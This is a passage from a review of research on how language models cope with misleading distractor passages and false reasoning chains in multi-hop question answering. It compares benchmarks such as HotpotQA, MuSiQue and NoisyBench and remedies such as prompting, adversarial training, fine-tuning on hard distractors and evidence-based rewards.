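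False chains make it harder to answer by elimination. Adding the fake paragraphs and removing the Spy Hunter paragraph leaves a complete chain to Jonathan Fields and only half of the chain to Dawes. That probably explains much of the higher BNR on the questions with fakes. Still, about half the answers did not change. Some of those may reflect careful reading, since a model can still reject Road Blaster because Atari made it.

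### Why the two HotpotQA samples aren't a before and after

The HotpotQA row and the last row do not seem comparable, even though both sets of questions come from HotpotQA. Comparing them would imply that false chains raise accuracy by 6.6 points, from 81.2% to 87.8%, which is implausible.

The two samples contain different kinds of questions. Bhuiya and colleagues used only questions with a bridge entity, after annotators had removed many that were faulty or needed just one step. The other sample comes from all of HotpotQA, which also includes comparison questions. Many of these have only two possible answers, so a model can often answer correctly with half the evidence missing, which lowers BNR.

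The removals may differ too. For HotpotQA, Tao and colleagues cut the evidence sentences that came from one article, but for the questions with fakes they say only that they removed one gold support. To measure how the fakes affect accuracy or BNR, they would have to run the same questions with and without the fakes.

The 87.8% is still useful because it limits the share of the drop that ambiguity can explain. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found problems with up to 30% of the questions they sampled from reading tests, including HotpotQA. Most of the faulty questions were open-ended, with too many acceptable answers to list easily. Such ambiguity may not cause problems until a false chain supplies a second answer.

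If the 2026 models found the reference answer to 87.8% of the questions with two fake paragraphs, ambiguity and all other problems together affected only about 12% of their answers. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 20.6 points of F1 that GPT-3.5 lost with two fakes, though it could in principle explain GPT-4's loss of 7.2 points. The 12% limit is approximate, because a model can also match the reference answer to an ambiguous question through memory or luck.

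### Questions rebuilt to need every step

Tao and colleagues also rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that answering them would require every step. They replaced the people, places and things in the question and its evidence with invented ones, and split some facts into two sentences that are useful only together. They then added at least one complete false chain for each step.

In the paper's example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, displayed at Harbor Museum, and Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, displayed at West Museum. When asked where the son's manuscript is displayed, a model should answer "Harbor Museum", but one that confuses son with nephew will answer "West Museum". Two annotators, with a third settling disagreements, checked 100 of the rebuilt questions and accepted 98.

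BNR rose from 27.4% on the original questions to 94.4% on the rebuilt versions of the same questions. It rose by nearly the same amount on questions that a model got right in both versions, so the change doesn't come from comparing easy questions with hard ones. Between 90% and 93% of right answers stayed right after background text was removed, compared with about 6% after evidence was removed.

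A model that guesses among complete chains would also have a high BNR, because removing a gold paragraph breaks the true chain and leaves only false ones to choose from. But the three models scored between 68.5% and 83.5% with the full text, which is too high for pure guessing. A two-step question has at least two false chains, so a random choice among the chains would be right at most a third of the time. For the mixture of two-, three- and four-step questions, the limit is about 29%.

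So current models can connect facts about people absent from their training data, and they usually reject the false chains. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they answer mainly from surface cues.

Guessing is still a good possible explanation for the drop in older models. On parts of the same set, GPT-4o fell from 62.6% to 17.8%, and the average for six older models fell from 57.9% to 18.2%. The best of them, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, scored 31.5%. Most of these scores are lower than random guessing among the minimum number of chains would give, but many questions have more false chains than the minimum, and the split facts make the true chain harder to follow.

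For the three current models, between 64% and 70% of wrong answers exactly matched the end of a planned false chain, so the models were not just confused by extra text or unable to find an answer. But a model that guesses, overlooks "son", or follows a cue would give the same answer, so the match can't show which of these caused the errors.

### Which changes made the evidence necessary?

To find out what each change contributed, Tao and colleagues took 80 of the questions and added the changes in stages. They first discarded seven questions whose original versions were flawed. One asked which team the 2017 BBC African Footballer of the Year plays for. The reference answer was Egypt's national team, but the models named his club. Another asked which county borders Bancroft's county, but several do.

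The false chains came in two kinds. A strict chain departs from the true one only at the step under test. For instance, the son might have translated a second manuscript instead of writing it. A flexible chain may instead depart at a later step, for example with a manuscript that he did write but that a museum stores and doesn't display. These are the average results for the 73 remaining questions:

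| Version | Accuracy, six older models | Accuracy, three 2026 models | BNR, 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with flexible false chains | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict false chains | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with both kinds | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The second row is the most informative about the memory explanation. Inventing the names and rewriting the evidence more than doubled the BNR of the 2026 models but lowered their accuracy by only 1.9 points. Before the change, the models could often answer without a piece of the evidence, probably because they remembered the facts. When memory could no longer help, they used the evidence and did almost as well, so they had been able to use memory as a shortcut without depending on it.

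BNR was still only 57.9% at that stage, perhaps because the text often contained just one plausible answer. Adding either kind of false chain raised BNR by nearly 30 points.

The false chains lowered accuracy by 39 points for the older models and 10 points for the 2026 models. On average, strict chains lowered accuracy more than flexible ones in both groups. A strict chain is identical to the true chain up to the altered step, so the two may differ by only a word or phrase. The larger drop from strict chains is consistent with the idea that models overlook details, but with 73 questions, the difference between strict and flexible chains is too small to be reliable for the newer models.

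Tao and colleagues also built 216 questions into documents of up to 575,000 tokens and tested sixteen models at their highest reasoning settings. Average accuracy over three runs ranged from 26.1% for Kimi K2.6 to 82.6% for Claude Opus 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol second at 64.5%. In multiple-choice form, the same models scored between 58.3% and 72.2% on the original questions, but between 35.2% and 94.4% on the rebuilt ones. Scores on the original questions had therefore obscured large differences in how well the models connect facts when they need the evidence to answer.

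### Answers that flip while the average stays level

An average can also hide changes within a single model. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before exam and factual questions. This text contains no rival answer, no false chain and almost no words from the question. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four tests.

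Individual questions changed much more. The researchers asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, and calculated the change in the share of right answers. They then used two measures:

- instability = average size of the change per question, ignoring its direction
- worst-tail degradation = average loss among the 10% of questions that got worst

If one question goes from 80% to 30% and another from 30% to 80%, average accuracy doesn't change at all, but instability is 50 points. Some variation would occur even if the researchers repeated the test without adding text, so they estimated how much and subtracted it. These are results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

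| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but it fell by about 20 points on the tenth of questions with the largest losses. The affected questions differed by model, and accuracy was no more likely to change on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. The models in the table answered without written reasoning. Even a low reasoning setting made GPT-5.4 much more stable, though its accuracy still fell a lot on some questions.

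This weakens the AddDoc evidence slightly. An unchanged average counts against widespread word matching without showing that no answer depended on it.

The drop under false chains is the number of points lost minus the number gained, so a fall of 20 points could mean that 20 answers in 100 went from right to wrong, or that 28 did and 8 went from wrong to right. Some of those changes might have happened with any new text in the prompt. But random changes largely cancel out, so they can't explain why the four LLMs in the main 2024 experiment all lost between 12 and 24 points on average. Comparing the answers question by question, with several attempts at each and a control that changes only harmless text, would show how many of the losses the false chains caused.

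## What makes models more robust to misleading passages?

Training on distractors has produced the largest gains, but not reliably. Some of those gains probably come from models learning to answer from memory rather than to read more carefully. Changing the prompt takes much less work but usually helps only a little.

*Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) divides remedies into those that train the model and those that clean up the passages before the model reads them. Filtering belongs to the second group and, as described earlier, helps mostly by shortening the prompt. Blocking intrusion heads, which recovered about half of the lost accuracy, fits neither group because it changes how the model runs without training it.

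### Changing the prompt

Bhuiya and colleagues tried two prompting methods on Llama-2, using questions with two fake paragraphs and altered ordinary words. One method samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most common. The other adds an instruction to ignore irrelevant text. These are the F1 scores without and with the fakes:

| Prompt | Llama-2-13B | Loss | Llama-2-70B | Loss |
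|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 39.8 → 20.4 | 19.4 | 49.4 → 34.4 | 15.0 |
| Majority of several answers | 40.1 → 23.9 | 16.2 | 49.6 → 36.0 | 13.6 |
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant text | 38.8 → 21.5 | 17.3 | 49.6 → 29.8 | 19.8 |

Taking the majority answer reduced the loss by 3.2 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one. (Bhuiya and colleagues report a gain of 4.2 points, which doesn't match any of their figures.) The instruction helped the smaller model slightly but increased the larger model's loss. At most 119 questions had altered ordinary words, so each loss has a standard error of about 4 points by Miller's formulas, and chance could explain all of these differences.

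There is also reason to expect little from a majority vote. Suppose a model answers the Spy Hunter question five times and always says either Dawes or Fields. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 68% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, this falls to 32%. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but lowers accuracy on questions where the model usually follows the false chain. It also multiplies the compute needed for an answer by the number of samples.

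A different weakness of the instruction is that it doesn't specify which text is irrelevant. A model that misidentifies Road Blaster as the game in the question will treat the paragraph about Jonathan Fields as highly relevant.

*LODESTAR* (2026) describes a more specific warning, which the researchers developed through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) without changing the model that answers the questions. The method compares the answers that the model gives from different passages and picks the one with the lowest entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

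- entropy = −sum of p × log(p) over all possible next tokens

Here p is the probability of each token. Entropy is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one token and high if it spreads the probability about evenly over many tokens. But a misleading passage can make a model assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

One version of the learned prompt contains a warning that the passage may concern "a similar entity or context but not the specific one asked for", which describes Road Blaster well. The warning raised entropy by an average of 0.258 for passages that led to wrong answers, but by only 0.007 for passages that led to right answers. For the most tempting wrong passage on each question, the increase was 0.377, compared with 0.106 for the best supporting passage. So the warning reduced confidence mostly when the passage was misleading. But a method that chooses between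 passages may not suit a question whose evidence is split across two.

Lee and colleagues tested three automated methods in which Gemini 3 revised the prompt or built up notes for the model. The gains were small, and the methods sometimes discarded information that the model needed. The researchers also recommend putting the question after all the passages, which takes no extra effort. When unrelated chat messages came after the question, models tended to respond to the last message instead.

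### Adversarial training in 2019

Jiang and Bansal trained their networks on the same kind of fakes that had fooled them. They made AddDoc versions of HotpotQA's training questions, chose 40% of these at random, and added them to the ordinary training set. Some of the networks also learned to pick out the sentences that support the answer. The table shows exact match before and after the extra training:

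| Network | Ordinary test, before | AddDoc, before | Ordinary test, after | AddDoc, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Baseline, with supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, with supporting sentences | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

The two-step network focused on a different part of the question at each step, and it had extra training in finding the bridge entity.

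Adversarial training improved every network's AddDoc score by at least 6 points. After this training, the two networks that also learned to find supporting sentences scored almost as well on AddDoc as on the ordinary test. Their accuracy on the ordinary test also improved, while the other networks lost at most 2 points.

Training the baseline to find the evidence raised its AddDoc score from 26.7 to 34.0, even before it had been trained on any fake passages. The two-step network's score fell slightly with the same training.

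Jiang and Bansal then tested the trained networks on what they call new adversaries. These were still AddDoc documents, but the researchers either used eight per gold paragraph instead of four or put them at the beginning of the text instead of in random places. Changing the position made almost no difference, and doubling the number lowered scores by 1 to 4 points. This shows that the networks had not just memorised where the fakes were, but it doesn't show that they could handle fakes made in another way.

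The baseline still made the same kind of mistake after training, but less often. Among the questions it answered correctly without the fake documents, 95.4% of its wrong answers once they were added included text from a fake document, compared with 96.3% before training.

### Fine-tuning on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues used their measure of distracting effect to choose passages for fine-tuning two Llama models. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and built a prompt with five passages for each:

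1. They collected candidate passages from ordinary search, from search with a reranker, and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the four kinds described earlier.
2. They added results from a "skewed" search, designed to find passages related to the question but not to its answer.
3. They removed any passage that contained or implied the right answer and ranked the rest by distracting effect.
4. In half of the prompts, they combined one relevant passage with the four most distracting ones. In the other half, they used the five most distracting passages and no relevant one.

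The skewed search relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Instead of searching with the question's embedding, the researchers subtracted the answer's:

- search embedding = embedding of question − λ × embedding of answer

They set λ to 1. At 0.5, the results were almost the same as an ordinary search's, and at 2, many of them had little to do with the question.

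Using several methods to produce distracting passages was worthwhile. Search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage more often than any other single method, but other methods produced it for about 48% of questions.

For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on the top five ordinary search results, and on the top five after reranking. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions from Natural Questions:

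| Training passages | No passage has the answer | A passage has the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary search results | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Reranked search results | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Hard distractors | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Training on hard distractors instead of ordinary search results raised accuracy by 11 points when no passage contained the answer, but lowered it by 2.6 points when one did.

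The overall gain of 2.5 points depends on the mixture of prompts in the test. Some prompts contained search results and others contained hard distractors, and the separate scores show that the training helped only with the second kind:

| Test passages | Trained on ordinary search results | Trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 54.9 | 51.8 |
| Reranked search results | 54.4 | 50.8 |
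| Hard distractors | 39.1 | 47.6 |

Judging by the overall scores, about half of the test prompts had hard distractors. The training lowers scores by 3 to 4 points on search results and raises them by 8.5 on hard distractors, so it helps overall only if more than about 30% of prompts have hard distractors. A developer whose search tool returns ordinary passages would be better off training on those.

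The trade-off was milder on three other sets of questions, where Llama-3.1-8B gained 5 to 12 points when no passage had the answer and lost at most 2 when one did. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B improved in both situations on all three sets.

Practice at ignoring the passages and answering from memory, rather than a learned ability to recognise distractors, could account for both the 11-point gain and the small loss. In half of the hard training prompts, no passage contained the answer, so the model had to produce it from memory. Only about a fifth of the prompts built from search results seem to have lacked the answer, so the model trained on hard distractors had much more of this practice. To separate the two effects, every training set would need the same share of prompts whose passages lack the answer.

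*LongTraceRL* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison because it changed only the distractors and kept the questions and gold passages the same. The model trained with random distractors scored lowest (55.7). Only 1.35% of those distractors mentioned a person, place or thing from the chain of reasoning, so they were easy to dismiss. Models trained with distractors that were harder by this measure generally scored higher. This supports training on hard distractors, though the paper used reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning on answers.

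### Irrelevant documents in AliceAI's training

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian technology company Yandex, reports a similar remedy in a much larger model. Yandex had trained the model to handle long prompts partly with questions it could answer from the supplied documents. This raised its scores on standard long-context tests but also made it rely too heavily on documents.

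To measure the problem, Yandex asked factual questions in two ways. In the first, the prompt contained four example questions with their answers, followed by the question itself. In the second, each example also came with documents that supported its answer, while the final question came with related documents that didn't contain the answer. The examples therefore suggested that the answer would be in the documents, but the model had to remember it.

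The irrelevant documents lowered the score by 30–40% in relative terms. After Yandex added training examples with irrelevant documents, the drop shrank to 10%. A model that scored 60 without documents would have fallen to about 40 before the change and 54 after it.

This is a large improvement, and it required only a change in the training data. But the documents in this test never contain the answer, so the test can't measure whether the model, like Llama-3.1-8B, became worse at using documents that do. It also can't measure whether the model can tell a false chain from a true one, because the prompt contains no true chain.

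### Rewarding a model for finding the evidence

The training methods above mainly teach a model to answer correctly despite distractors. Lee and colleagues also rewarded models for finding the useful text while reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times and training makes the better attempts more likely.

The training questions covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. Many came with distractors and a hint, a passage with helpful background but not the answer. As the model reasoned, it was supposed to copy or paraphrase the useful information between two markers. A second model compared this with the reference text and gave a reward if they matched. Lee and colleagues call this the rationale-aware reward and added it to the usual reward for a right answer.

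Suppose a model makes three attempts at the Spy Hunter question, and each reward is worth one point:

| Attempt | Answer reward | Evidence reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the gold paragraphs and answers "Adam Dawes" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Answers "Adam Dawes" from memory | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cites the Road Blaster paragraphs and answers "Jonathan Fields" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the answer reward alone, the first two attempts would score the same, so training would encourage answering from memory as much as reading the paragraphs. The evidence reward gives a higher score to the attempt that used the right paragraphs. During training, it also reduced the share of reasoning that distractors led astray.

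Lee and colleagues compared this method with three others: a prompt format meant to help models search long collections of documents, supervised fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce the correct answers and references), and reinforcement learning with the answer reward alone. These are the averages for all eleven tests in NoisyBench, with hard distractors:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
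|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Answer reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Answer and evidence rewards | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

The two rewards together gave the best average for every model. But on MuSiQue, the multi-hop test closest to HotpotQA, they came first for none of them:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
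|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 8.1 | 46.5 |
| Prompting | 22.0 | 13.1 | 52.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.2 | 7.1 | 22.9 |
| Answer reward | 22.4 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| Answer and evidence rewards | 20.5 | 30.3 | 51.9 |

For both Qwen3 models, the prompt format without any training raised the MuSiQue score slightly more than training with the two rewards did. Only the DeepSeek model gained much more from reinforcement learning than from the prompt format, and it did better when only its answers were rewarded.

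Most of the improvement in Qwen3-4B's average score came from tests other than passage-based question answering. Its score rose by 16 points on graduate-level science questions and by 11 on competition mathematics, but by only 3 or 4 on each of the three passage-based tests.

The averages can also be misleading. The DeepSeek model's average quadrupled, from 6.3 to 25.6, largely because the average is a harmonic mean. Its score on one test of tool use in retail customer service rose from 0.8 to 7.2, which alone would have raised the average to about 17. The model's ordinary mean rose from 27 to 42.

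Qwen3-4B's baseline score of 24.6 is also doubtful, because the same untreated model averages 32.7 with hard distractors in the main NoisyBench results. The largest difference is in competition mathematics, where its two scores are 59.3 and 14.4. The training comparison may have used different settings, such as a shorter limit on reasoning, but Lee and colleagues don't say. If 32.7 is the right baseline, the two rewards improved the average by less than a point.

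Supervised fine-tuning sharply lowered the average score of both Qwen3 models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages a model's existing skills. Fine-tuning didn't do this to Amiraz and colleagues' models, perhaps because their training was much lighter. Amiraz and colleagues adjusted a small set of added weights using 800 questions, then tested the models on similar questions with short answers. Lee and colleagues trained reasoning models and tested them on tasks ranging from mathematics to customer service.

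Reinforcement learning needs the most computation of these methods, because the model has to answer each training question several times and a judge has to check each attempt. For the two smaller models, the judge used as many processors as the model being trained. But training with the evidence reward also improved scores on prompts without distractors, so it didn't have the side effect that Amiraz and colleagues found.

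### Would these remedies work against unfamiliar false chains?

A remedy is much more useful if it works on misleading passages that differ from those in the training data. The experiments vary in how well they test this:

| Remedy | Distractors in training | Distractors in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or added instruction | None | GPT-4's fake paragraphs |
| Adversarial training | AddDoc | AddDoc, in other numbers and positions |
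| Fine-tuning on hard distractors | Search results and passages by Claude | The same kinds, with new questions |
| AliceAI's extra examples | Irrelevant documents | Related documents without the answer |
| Answer and evidence rewards | Random text and model-written passages | For MuSiQue, the test's own distractors |

Only the first row involves the fake paragraphs of Bhuiya and colleagues, and the remedies in that row helped least. The researchers suggest that training on such paragraphs could teach models to reason better, but they didn't try it.

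Lee and colleagues' MuSiQue results are the best evidence that training can carry over to unfamiliar distractors in multi-hop questions. The passages came from a different source than those used in training. Training had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and most distractors in NoisyBench are longer than 12,000, so the prompts were probably much longer too. All three models improved, though two improved by only 3 to 5 points. But MuSiQue's distractors don't form complete chains to a wrong answer, so a model could improve on them without getting better at rejecting wrong answers that such chains support, like Road Blaster.

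The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B described earlier learned to reject false chains, but only in short texts built from the same templates as its training examples, and real paragraphs are much more varied.

The training set in *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* is more realistic. It has 6,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, in prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and its distractors include the partly false chains mentioned earlier. The researchers kept only questions that a Qwen3 model got right in some but not all of its eight attempts. Such questions suit reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from a question if every attempt earns the same reward.

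Training on false chains could teach a model a new shortcut. If a language model wrote all the false chains and people wrote all the gold paragraphs, the model being trained could learn to ignore text that sounds machine-written. It would then do well on similar fakes but fail on a misleading passage from a real website. Jiang and Bansal guarded against a simpler version of this problem by adding real paragraphs that contained the fakes' titles.

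A convincing test would therefore train a model on false chains from one writer and test it on chains from another, preferably including some built from real text. It would also include the same questions without false chains, to check that the model hadn't just become less likely to use the passages it is given. Invented names, as in REALHOP, would keep the model from answering from memory.
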